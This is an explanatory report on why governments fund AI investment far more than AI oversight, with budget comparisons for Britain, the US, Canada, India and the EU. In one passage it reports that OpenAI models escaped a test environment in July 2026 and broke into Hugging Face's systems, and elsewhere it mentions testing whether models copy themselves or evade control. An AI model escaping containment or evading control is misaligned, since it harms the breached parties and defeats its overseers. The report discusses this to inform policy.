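# Why governments favour AI investment announcements over oversight infrastructure

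## What is being compared: investment announcements and oversight bodies

Governments spend money on artificial intelligence (AI) both to expand it and to oversee it. They fund computing centres, research laboratories and young companies, and they court private firms that promise to build at their own expense. For oversight, they pay people to test AI models, check developers' claims about them and collect reports when something goes wrong. Governments that do both usually spend far more on expansion than on oversight.

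Britain is one example. *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, a UK government press release from January 2026, puts the government's commitment to public compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) at over £2 billion. More than £1 billion of that will go to expanding the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers that researchers and start-ups use for free, and up to £750 million will pay for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Three months earlier, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) had published a planned budget of £60 million a year until 2029/30 for the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models.

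Comparing the £2 billion for compute with AISI's £60 million exaggerates the gap, because the first figure covers several years and the second covers one. AISI's funding over the four years from 2026/27 totals £240 million, so compute gets roughly eight times as much. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI without giving a period (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If all of it falls within the same four years, the ratio drops to under six to one.

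### What counts as investment

Here, an investment announcement is a public statement by a government that public or private money will go to AI computing, research or industry. The most conspicuous announcements are for public compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, counted 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018. Other announcements fund research centres or support companies directly. Alongside the AISI money, the Treasury promised an AI centre of excellence in Manchester and £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI firms.

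Governments also publicise private investment. OpenAI's Stargate project, a programme of very large data centres, has partnerships with countries including Norway, India and the United Arab Emirates, and the chip maker Nvidia builds "AI factories" with national telecoms companies. Governments may put little of their own money into such projects and still present them as national infrastructure. This affects any comparison with oversight, because the treasury pays inspectors' salaries but does not fund a company's pledge.

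### What counts as oversight

Oversight infrastructure is the staff, legal powers, tools and reporting systems with which a state tests, audits and monitors AI. It consists mostly of people. The AI Security Institute, for example, has more than 100 technical staff, whose jobs are less familiar than a construction worker's.

Evaluators run structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Suppose a company gives an institute access to a new model shortly before release, and the institute wants to know how much the model would help someone break into a computer network. An evaluator builds a set of practice break-ins, writes the software through which the model attempts them, and runs each attempt many times. Evaluators then spend a lot of time reading the logs, because only there can they see whether a model failed because the test was faulty or succeeded by a route nobody intended.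 By the end of the week, they have a set of success rates and a note on which safeguards held, and they have probably had a call with the company. AISI's evaluators also test whether models could copy themselves, manipulate people or evade control.

Audit capacity is the ability to check a developer's claims and conduct against a standard, with access to evidence. An auditor starts from a claim rather than a model. If a company has promised not to release any model that fails certain safety tests, the auditor asks for the test records, compares their dates with the release date, interviews the people who signed off, and records whether the company kept its promise. Without a legal or contractual right to see the files, the auditor can do little more than read the company's own account. When an audit finds a violation, enforcement staff, mainly lawyers and investigators, take over to demand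 documents, negotiate corrections and pursue penalties.

The incident desk deals with AI failures that have already happened. Incident reporting systems require or allow developers or others to tell an authority about these failures. A report might describe how an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) deleted a customer's records. The officer finds out which model was involved, judges how urgent the case is, searches earlier reports for the same fault, and warns other users if there is a pattern. Most reports will be minor, and the desk is most useful for the few that match earlier ones.

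Official totals for "AI safety" do not follow these definitions. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the British package of October 2026 at more than £700 million for AI safety and technology firms. The £120 million for AISI is clearly oversight, as is £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. But the package also includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £60 million for a scheme that uses AI agents for cyber defence, and neither is oversight of AI. Some of the money that ministers announce as investment also helps evaluators, because AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public compute.

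### From pledge to money

Public money goes through three stages. A minister announces a sum, Parliament grants money for a stated purpose (an appropriation), and the department pays it out as the work proceeds. The three amounts may not match, and the Edinburgh supercomputer went wrong between the announcement and the appropriation.

In 2023 the Conservative government announced £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and a further £500 million for the AI Research Resource. The new Labour government dropped both plans in August 2024, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. DSIT said the previous government had allocated no new funding for either programme, City AM reported in *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. A separate £300 million for the AI Research Resource went ahead because that money was already in place. By then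 the University of Edinburgh had built a £31 million facility for the computer, according to Times Higher Education. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the project "did not exist in the first place" (Times Higher Education, *Kyle*, 2024).

Ministers announced the Edinburgh supercomputer again in the Spending Review of June 2025, which sets departmental budgets for several years. The chancellor pledged up to £750 million for it and, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted, £240 million for AISI. Building work began in earnest in 2026. *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026), from EPCC, the Edinburgh centre that will run the machine, records that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, visited the site in September and signed the steel beam that completes the building's frame. By then governments had promised the same supercomputer at least twice,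 at two different prices, and it was not yet running.

Investment announcements repeat and overlap, so adding them up can count the same money twice. A second £2 billion figure covers the government's whole AI plan, which Wired-Gov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) says runs from 2026-27 to 2029-30. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that this sum includes both AISI's £240 million and the expansion of the AI Research Resource, so adding it to the £2 billion for compute counts the Research Resource twice.

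The gap between appropriation and spending gets less attention. DSIT described its figures as a guide that will not necessarily match what it spends, and it kept the freedom to shift money between years and to take it from programmes that underspend. Procurement records are also an imperfect guide to spending, because many European contracts are umbrella agreements. Stanford HAI warned that the published value of these agreements is usually the maximum the buyer may spend.

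Private investment pledges do not go through parliamentary appropriation, so no parliament can hold anyone to them, and a company can withdraw. In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew from a major British data-centre agreement after grid connection delays reportedly pushed the site's power supply into the 2030s, according to Modern Scot's *Microsoft Quits UK Data Centre Over Grid Delays* (2026).

### The AI safety institutes

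The oversight bodies are new. An AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. Britain created the first, which began as a taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted an international summit on AI safety. Japan set up its institute in January 2024. The United States followed in February with $10 million for an institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and Canada announced plans for its own in April. The sums, and the dates for Japan, the United States and Canada, come from *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*, published by OMFIF, a think tank on central banking and economic policy. It dates the British institute to April 2023, when the taskforce began.

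Both bodies have since been renamed, and in each case the first renaming dropped the word "safety". The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, treated the term as part of an effort by the president and technology executives to change how the public sees the industry.

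Neither body can compel a developer to do anything. ABC News compared CAISSI with the American road safety regulator, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet, whereas CAISSI tests models that companies choose to share. In September 2026 Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. British ministers have taken a firmer line in public, but they too rely on requests. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), issued on 30 November, Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also called for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check their risk management. His government is putting a 24-hour reporting duty through Parliament,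 but it covers serious cyber attacks on essential services, not AI failures as such.

Laws, rather than the institutes, can compel companies to act. Since August 2025, European Union rules have required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish certain information, and providers of the riskiest models must also assess and reduce the dangers. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. Someone has to read what the companies submit, so the comparison should include enforcement staff and incident desks as well as the institutes.

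### The question and its rival answers

Oversight may be small because it earns politicians little credit, but at least four other explanations, none of which depends on voters, would produce much the same pattern. Credit claiming means acting so that voters believe a particular politician caused something they want. A minister can sign a steel beam, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for an accident that never happened. If credit claiming explains the budgets, oversight should grow when voters begin to notice and reward it.

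- Budget rules may favour buildings over salaries. The 2025 Spending Review fixed capital budgets (money for lasting assets) until 2029-30 but day-to-day budgets only until 2028-29, as the Henry Royce Institute's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set out.
- Lobbying may tilt decisions towards the industry's wishes. Companies supplied 13% of the witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress of 2017–18 and 37% in the Congress that began in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, though appearing at a hearing is only a rough sign of influence.
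- The case for growth may simply be strong. The British Treasury, Koopman reported, cited estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a government that believed this would pay for compute even if nobody thanked it.
- Officials may doubt that oversight achieves much. AISI itself has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A sceptical finance ministry could take that as a reason to hold back, although it is at least as good a reason to pay for better methods.

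Several of these explanations could be true at once, and they call for different remedies. For example, publicity for AISI's work would not change an accounting rule.

A small oversight budget is not necessarily inadequate. Supercomputers are expensive because chips and electricity are expensive, while a testing body mainly pays for specialists' time, and crash-testing cars costs much less than making them. A better test is whether work goes undone, such as when nobody evaluates a model before release or follows up an incident report. By that test, there is some reason to suspect that the British budget was too small. DSIT planned AISI's £60 million a year "to maintain current operations", and a year later AISI wrote to the prime minister that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models", in a letter that he read to MPs and that Byrne (2026) transcribed in *Today’s AI debate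 with Andy Burnham*. A flat budget is poorly suited to work that is speeding up. The additional £120 million suggests that ministers had come to the same view, though it does not settle how much would be enough.

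## Budget records: what governments promised for AI and what they gave to oversight

Britain's spending is the easiest to compare, because one department set both kinds of budget for the same four years. DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, an October 2025 press release on research and development (R&D), lists £240 million for AISI alongside more than £38 billion for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. UKRI has since committed £1.6 billion directly to AI, its biggest single area of investment for 2026 to 2030. Britain therefore planned to spend nearly seven times as much on AI through UKRI alone as on AISI. DSIT planned a flat budget for AISI, while the budget of ARIA, an agency that backs long-term, high-risk research, will rise from £220 million to £400 million a year by 2029/30.

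Elsewhere, the investment and oversight figures often come from different documents and years. The table below covers five governments and excludes private pledges, which need separate treatment. The last column divides public investment by oversight funding in local currency, so exchange rates don't affect the ratio.

| | Public AI investment | Oversight budget | Years covered | Investment per unit of oversight |
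|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £1.6 billion (UKRI's AI funding) | £240 million (AISI) | 2026/27 to 2029/30 for both | about 7 |
| Canada | C$2 billion (compute) | C$50 million (safety institute) | five years from 2024/25 for both | 40 |
| United States | $5.9 billion (AI grants and contracts) | $55 million (AI work at the standards agency, NIST) | 2024 against fiscal 2026 | about 110 |
| India | ₹10,351 crore (IndiaAI Mission without its safety line) | ₹20.46 crore (Safe and Trusted AI) | five years from 2024 for both | about 500 |
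| European Union | €50 billion (public part of InvestAI) | €46.5 million (AI Office's initial budget) | five years assumed for both | about 1,100 |

The British and Canadian rows each compare sums that a government set at the same time for the same years. The European row compares a political target with the starting budget of a new office. Its ratio could be wrong by a large factor, so the table should not be read as a ranking.

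Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$2 billion over five years for computing capacity and C$50 million over the same period for a new safety institute. In March 2024, India's cabinet approved about ₹10,372 crore (roughly $1.25 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission. It allotted 44% of this to compute and about $2.5 million, or 0.2%, to Safe and Trusted AI, which covers things like technical tools, self-assessment checklists and guidelines. Little of that $2.5 million is for oversight infrastructure as defined here, since nobody else checks the answers when a company assesses itself. The figures for both countries are plans, and actual spending may differ.

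### Congress and the American standards agency

The US Congress passed the fiscal 2026 appropriations bill covering the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISSI's parent agency, in January 2026. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the accompanying instructions, which require NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement and allow "up to $10,000,000" for work through CAISSI, which then still had its earlier name. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could give the centre less and still follow the instructions.

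ABC News puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. AISI's budget is £60 million, or about $81 million at $1.35 to the pound. The American figure has barely changed since the institute started in 2024. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), a comparison by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, placed the United States behind Britain, the EU, Canada and Singapore in announced funding. The group also mentioned that the American institute worked in a leaky building.

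NIST's total funding rose by $690 million in 2026, to $1.85 billion. According to *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), about $663 million of the increase goes to projects that individual members of Congress requested for outside organisations, while funding for NIST's own research fell by $13.25 million. Part of the increase comes from Congress resuming such projects after funding none in 2025, but the 2026 sum is still more than double that of 2024.

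According to Federal Budget IQ, members who request one of these projects must disclose who will receive the money, so each project has a politician and a named beneficiary attached to it. That fits the credit-claiming explanation well. The explanation fits less well with the $40 million that Congress added in the same budget to maintain and repair NIST's buildings, including new roofs. That amount is four times CAISSI's ceiling, and few voters will notice the work.

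For fiscal 2027 the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed up to $15 million for the centre. Model testing might gain much less than the $5 million increase, because the committee told NIST to fund a grant programme from the same sum, for the security of AI chips and ways to verify their location. For comparison, the same report includes up to $8 million towards training emergency workers to use drones.

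Supporters of a larger budget have described it as an investment in competitiveness. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), sent to the committee's leaders in April, a coalition of 26 organisations asks for more money so that the United States can keep its "edge" in AI. The signatories include the software company Workday and a software industry association as well as AI safety groups. Congress had not settled the matter by late autumn, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December 2026. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes both the funding levels and the protective conditions attached to them as unsettled.

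The investment side of the American ratio consists mostly of research grants. Stanford HAI counted about $5.9 billion of federal AI spending in 2024, of which $5.1 billion was grants. Roughly four-fifths of the grant money came from the health department (which includes the National Institutes of Health) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The defence department accounted for most of the much smaller spending on contracts. So a large share of what counts here as AI investment is probably medical and scientific research that uses or studies AI, spread over thousands of awards. Every state received grants between 2013 and 2024. Wyoming received the least, but its total of $11.7 million over that period is still more than CAISSI gets in a year.

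The same 2026 appropriation includes a much smaller sum for public compute. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives American researchers access to computing power, got $30 million, only three times CAISSI's ceiling. Comparing those two lines alone understates the priority Washington gives computing over oversight, because the Energy Department runs large supercomputers on other budgets and private companies build most American AI capacity. The choice of budget line therefore matters as much in these comparisons as the choice of country.

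### The European AI Office

Europe's headline figure is the €200 billion that the European Commission hopes to attract through InvestAI, a programme it launched in February 2025. The figure is closer to a target than a fund, though Computer Weekly's *Should the UK spend hundreds of billions on AI?* called it a fund. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke of adding €50 billion to the €150 billion that investors had earmarked for Europe over five years.

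Oversight spending is harder to measure. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the sections of the EU's AI Act that cover the most advanced models. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put its budget at €46.5 million, using figures from a think tank, the Center for Future Generations. That is less than half the £100 million AISI started with. The EU did not specify how many years its initial budget covered, so the Center for AI Policy assumed five. That would give the Office €9.3 million a year, or about €66,000 for each of its roughly 140 current staff. Employing technical specialists and paying for their offices, software and outside contracts presumably costs more than that, so the Commission's general accounts probably cover some of the Office's costs.

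Headcounts are a firmer guide, though the figures need some reconciling. In early 2025 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 people at the Office, about 30 of them implementing the Act, compared with more than 150 at AISI. He wanted over 200 working on the rules. By 2026 the total had passed 140, including more than 40 in the AI safety unit, according to a Commission reply reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Many of the others do not enforce rules. At least one of the six units the European Commission lists, "Excellence in AI and Robotics", appears to exist to promote the technology. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the two units handling compliance and the risks of advanced models had 71 people when enforcement began in August 2026. That is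 about half the Office's staff and well short of the more than 200 Voss wanted.

From 2 August 2026 the Office could demand documents, run its own evaluations, request access to models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff at that point. Britain has more evaluators, but they have no power to compel anyone.

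Officials announce recruitment plans repeatedly, much as they do investments. In November 2025 MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to hire 53 more people. On 31 July 2026 the Commission presented an expansion of 38, which McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, described as a new team. Politis then reported that about 40 more posts should become available during 2027. Some of these are probably the same jobs. In early October *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised *New York Times* reporting that the safety unit still had only about 40 people. Few of the promised recruits seem to have reached it by then.

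More staff would not have solved every problem. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, as Uuk noted, so it was unclear whether the AI Office could act on the breach. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business report, includes his remark and also describes the slow progress of national authorities, which must enforce much of the rest of the Act, including most rules for high-risk systems. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

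### One ratio, step by step

The British ratio in the table is about seven, but a critic or headline writer could use official numbers to reach a figure almost a hundred times higher by treating time and private money differently.

The largest available investment figure is £39 billion, which Computer Weekly calculated in February 2025 by adding up what the government had publicised over about six months. It included £25 billion for data centres, announced at an investment summit, and £14 billion announced in the 48 hours after ministers published their AI plan in January. The government also claimed that private companies had put an average of £200 million a day into British AI since Labour took office. Over about 190 days, that comes to £38 billion, so the two figures probably describe largely the same money, and adding them together would count it twice.

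| What the ratio compares | AI investment | AISI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicised pledges against one year of AISI | £39 billion | £60 million | 650 |
| The same pledges against four years of AISI | £39 billion | £240 million | 163 |
| UKRI's AI money over the same four years | £1.6 billion | £240 million | 6.7 |
| UKRI's money plus all public compute | £3.6 billion | £240 million | 15 |
| UKRI's money, with a tenth of it treated as oversight | £1.44 billion | £400 million | 3.6 |

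Dividing £39 billion by AISI's annual budget is unfair because data centres take years to build. If the companies spend the money over four years, the length of AISI's settlement, they spend £9.75 billion a year and the ratio falls from 650 to 163. The four-year period is a guess. Over ten years, they would spend £3.9 billion a year, or 65 times AISI's annual budget. The pledges date from 2024 and early 2025, while AISI's settlement starts in 2026/27, so the calculation treats the building work as starting later than it probably did.

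Almost all of the £39 billion is companies' own money, which the Treasury could not have given to AISI instead, so the right comparison is with public funding. Using UKRI's £1.6 billion, which covers the same four years, lowers the ratio to 6.7. Correcting the years divided the ratio by four, and removing private money divided it by another 24.

Britain probably planned to spend about seven times as much public money on AI development as on oversight, though the ratio could be anywhere from about four to fifteen depending on what is counted. Adding the government's £2 billion for compute to UKRI's £1.6 billion gives a ratio of 15, but this counts some money twice, since UKRI also lists spending on the AI Research Resource and the Cambridge supercomputer. The ratio falls to 3.6 if a tenth of UKRI's AI money went to responsible and trustworthy AI, one of the six priorities in its strategy,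 and all of that tenth counted as oversight. The extra £120 million for AISI could lower the central estimate to about 4.4.

Private pledges have a similar effect elsewhere. President Trump presented the American Stargate project at the White House in January 2025, but OpenAI and its partners promised the $500 billion, to be spent over four years. That $125 billion a year is about 2,300 times NIST's AI funding, while public spending is roughly 110 times that funding. Counting the whole €200 billion of InvestAI raises the European ratio from about 1,100 to about 4,300.

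Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Public money alone is the right measure of how a finance ministry ranks AI development against oversight. The private total is more relevant to whether an oversight body can keep up, because the models that evaluators must test come from those private data centres. The publicised figure may be best for testing whether politicians chase credit, since ministers choose to put it in front of voters.

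### Whether the money arrived

Announcements overstate a government's preference for AI investment if it spends little of what it promises, but the number of existing supercomputers suggests that a good deal does get built. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Stanford HAI counted 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers in China in 2025, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, and 41 in North America. The count excludes planned machines because plans change. Much of the European growth came from EuroHPC, a joint EU programme that pools money for supercomputers.

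Some individual projects have fared less well. The Edinburgh supercomputer was cancelled, and Microsoft withdrew from a British data-centre agreement. More often, it seems, the project goes ahead but the announced sum includes less new money than it first appeared to.

The White House launched the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up science with AI, in November 2025 without a defined budget. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, put its funding at $5 billion. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money will come from the NSF, NASA and other federal agencies, while total federal funding for research is set to fall in 2027. The pledge therefore mostly moves existing science money towards AI, which may still be a sensible use of it. Adding the $5 billion to the $5.9 billion in the table could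 count some grants twice. The pledge also covers no stated number of years, so it can't be converted to an annual figure for comparison with CAISSI's $10 million.

An appropriation is firmer than a pledge, but an administration can still delay spending the money. At the same hearing, members of the House science committee asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion of NSF grants that the administration had held up, and about "very large discrepancies" between planned spending and actual allocations for 2026. He said he was not aware of the details.

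Britain repeats announcements more openly. UKRI published its AI strategy during the international AI summit in India, where the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, cited "more than £1.6 billion in investment". Three sums in the strategy had already been announced separately: up to £137 million for AI in science, up to £250 million for cloud computing, and £36 million for the Cambridge supercomputer. UKRI acknowledged this in a note at the foot of its page. It does not say whether these sums, which total up to £423 million, are part of the £1.6 billion. If they are, about a quarter of that figure had been announced before.

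Governments also fall short on their oversight promises, as the European recruitment plans and the missing contact points suggest. The AI Office has lost staff to a rival as well. Transformer found from public profiles that at least two moved to AISI in 2025, which matters because so few people in the office have the necessary technical skills. Unfilled inspector posts are harder for journalists to notice than a cancelled supercomputer, which leaves a university with an empty building they can visit. The record of broken investment promises may therefore be fuller than the record of broken oversight promises, and a simple count of scandals would be misleading.

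### What the figures cannot settle

Governments define oversight spending differently. DSIT funds AISI from its R&D budget, so the official British total for research investment includes funding for the country's main oversight body. NIST's $55 million covers AI research and measurement in general, and only part of that work involves testing commercial models. The AI Office both enforces AI rules and promotes the technology. To get comparable totals, a researcher would have to go through each body's posts one by one.

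Some money for AI oversight comes from budgets that do not mention AI. When a financial regulator examines a bank's lending algorithm, or a medical regulator reviews a diagnostic program, the staff costs are part of the regulator's general budget. Research money sometimes pays for oversight too. In Britain, a UKRI research council and the British Academy jointly fund academic fellows, whom the council places in government bodies, including the communications regulator Ofcom, to work on AI regulation and safety. That spending would count as investment in most tallies, as would the public compute that AISI uses.

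Uneven investment data also weaken comparisons between countries. Stanford HAI found $20.4 billion of public AI spending in the United States between 2013 and 2024, and $1.6 billion in Britain, but almost four-fifths of the American total is grants, and the European data contain no grants. On contracts and similar agreements alone, the United States spent about $4.6 billion, which is less than three times the British figure rather than nearly thirteen times. Even then, the British sum often records the most a contract may cost, while the American one records money that agencies have committed.

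Some of these problems overstate the gap and others understate it, and their size matters more than their number. If uncounted oversight spending in Britain were as large as AISI's whole budget, the central ratio would halve to a little over three, which is a real gap but hardly a scandalous one. Uncounted spending is much less likely to explain the American gap. Even if other federal agencies together spent nine times as much on AI oversight as NIST does, public AI investment would still be about eleven times larger than oversight spending. The European ratio is too uncertain for this test, but the staffing figures do not depend on it. In the summer of 2026, the EU relied on 36 people to evaluate the most advanced models in a market of 27 countries.

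## Theory: why a new building earns credit and an avoided accident does not

Political scientists have been explaining for decades why governments neglect inspection and prevention. Most of their explanations assume that politicians want to win the next election, so they focus on what voters can see and whom voters will thank or blame for it. None of these scholars was writing about AI, and some of their arguments apply to it better than others.

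### Which benefits a politician can claim

The idea of credit claiming comes from *Congress* (Mayhew 1974), a study of how American legislators seek re-election. Mayhew argues that because Congress has 535 members, voters cannot credit or blame any one of them for everything the government does. Each member therefore has to find some piece of what government does and make a believable claim to have caused it.

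Members of Congress can most easily claim credit for what Mayhew called "particularized benefits". Such a benefit goes to a specific person, group or place, and is small enough that one member could plausibly be responsible for it. It also seems to be granted case by case, so the member appears to have had a hand in the decision. Social security cheques fail this second condition because everyone who qualifies gets one. A dam meets both conditions, and Mayhew thought "shiny construction projects" especially useful. A member may even get credit for a dam he had nothing to do with, since voters expect members of Congress to produce dams.

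Politicians rarely get credit for broad benefits. Hardly anyone believes a legislator who says he is responsible for curbing inflation, because many colleagues voted for the same bill and voters can't easily check who did what. AI testing has the same problem, and its benefits are even harder to show. If evaluators find a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, everyone is slightly safer, but no particular place benefits more than others, and nobody can point to the harm that would otherwise have happened. A supercomputer in Edinburgh, by contrast, is a visible benefit in a specific place.

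Mayhew did recognise that legislators can claim credit for obscure work if a small, attentive audience is watching. In the 1960s the postal unions followed the post office committees closely and rewarded helpful members with money and volunteers. AI oversight has a similar audience, including the groups that wrote to the House in April 2026 about the American centre's funding. But most of these groups probably have much less to offer at election time than a large union.

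Politicians can also win approval by what Mayhew called position taking, which means publicly stating a judgement that voters like, whether or not any action follows. One congressman told an interviewer that he had been proud of sponsoring a bill until he realised that constituents only cared that it might help people. He then stopped dwelling on his role and stressed his support for the bill instead. A politician can likewise take a firm position on AI safety without funding a single evaluator, so such statements are weak evidence that a budget will follow.

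R. Douglas Arnold examined the same problem from the voter's side in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). He used "traceability" to mean a voter's ability to link an outcome to a politician's act. It requires an effect that the voter notices, a government action that the voter can identify as the cause, and a visible contribution by the politician to that action. If any of these is missing, the voter cannot reward or punish anyone in particular.

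Voters often do not connect ordinary public spending with their representative. As Grimmer, Westwood and Messing (2013) explain in *The Impression of Influence*, a project may have no obvious link to the federal government, and voters who see that link may still not associate the project with their own representative. Legislators use press releases to make the connection clear. Constituents reward them for announcing money that they have not yet secured, or that has only a small chance of arriving, and the size of the sum makes little difference.

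Officials who run grant programmes take advantage of this by telling congressional offices about grants early, so that members can announce them before the agency does. The members then defend the programmes against cuts. A body that tests models has no such news to hand out, though the grants that the House committee wants to fund from the American centre's allocation might give that centre some.

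For prevention, though, Arnold's chain breaks at the first step, because there is no noticeable effect to explain. A government can announce that nothing went wrong, but voters have no reason to think that something would have otherwise.

Arnold added a reason why politicians might still fund oversight. Legislators worry about opinions that voters do not yet hold but might form if an opponent raised the matter at the next election. A vote against testing AI models may do a legislator no harm for years, until an accident lets a challenger use it in a campaign.

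### Who pays, and who gets the blame

James Q. Wilson, who edited *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. He used the term client politics for cases where a few people gain and everyone pays a little. The beneficiaries organise, while the people who pay barely notice. Public subsidy for data centres looks much like this, although residents who compete for the same land and electricity may notice the costs much more.

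When a law would benefit many people a little and cost a few firms a lot, those firms fight hard and most of the beneficiaries do not know they have anything at stake. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, because such laws need an advocate who can turn a scandal or crisis into public pressure. Ralph Nader's campaign for the American car safety law of 1966 is a familiar example. Compulsory audits of AI developers also fit this pattern.

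Voluntary testing is harder to classify. The public pays for it, and a company can tell its customers that a government body has examined its model. This fairly concentrated benefit for the industry helps explain why Workday and a software trade association joined safety groups in asking Congress for more testing money. By Wilson's reasoning, oversight that companies find useful should be easier to fund than oversight that can punish them.

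R. Kent Weaver's article *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame than about winning credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains of the same size. If a policy takes £100 from one person and gives £100 to another, the loser's anger outlasts the winner's gratitude, so the policy loses votes overall. Politicians therefore keep awkward issues off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to somebody else, or join the popular side once they can see which it is. They will even give up powers that could win them credit, for example by linking pensions automatically to prices instead of voting for a popular increase each year.

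On this view, an oversight body is a political risk as well as an expense. A minister who creates an inspectorate becomes partly responsible for whatever the inspectors miss, while one who leaves testing to companies can blame the companies. Politicians may overestimate this risk, however. *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk* (Wenzelburger, 2014) cites findings that voters do not systematically punish governments for cutting welfare, the standard example of a policy expected to attract blame.

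Credit and blame can both matter to the same policy over its lifetime. *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame* combines theories of the two and applies them to American asbestos policy from the 1920s to the 1980s. Asbestos is a useful comparison for AI because industry valued it and its harm took decades to appear, by which time many of the politicians who could have acted had left office.

### How a quiet year looks to a careful voter

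Weaver's argument relies on a bias in voters, but an unbiased voter would also give little credit for an accident that did not happen. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that a minister is competent. The chance of a serious AI incident in any year is 5% under a competent minister and 10% under an incompetent one. The voter sees only whether an incident happens.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the voter's new belief. After a quiet year it is

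(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.51.

The minister has gained about one percentage point. Now suppose the minister has also promised a new computing centre, which a competent minister would open on time in 80% of cases and an incompetent one in 40%. The same formula gives the voter's belief after each event.

| What the voter sees | Chance under a competent minister | Chance under an incompetent minister | Belief that the minister is competent |
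|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet year | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| A serious incident | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| The centre opens | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| The centre does not open | 20% | 60% | 25% |

A quiet year is weak evidence because it is likely under either minister. The voter would need about 13 quiet years in a row to become as confident as one opening makes her, and a single incident would cancel all 13.

Avoiding an accident earns even less credit when accidents are rarer. If the annual risk were 0.5% under a competent government and 1% under an incompetent one, a quiet year would raise the voter's belief in the government's competence by only about a tenth of a percentage point, and it would take nearly 140 quiet years to match the effect of one opening. An incident would still cut that belief to 33%. Governments may therefore earn the least credit for preventing the disasters that most need preventing.

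The table also shows that a minister who cared only about this voter's opinion would put the effort into opening the centre. Raising the chance of opening it from 40% to 80% raises the voter's belief by an average of nearly 17 points. Reducing the risk of an incident from 10% to 5% raises it by an average of 0.9 points, because it adds five percentage points to the chance that the belief ends the year at 51% instead of 33%. The gain from the centre is 18 times as large, even though halving the risk of a serious incident might do far more good.

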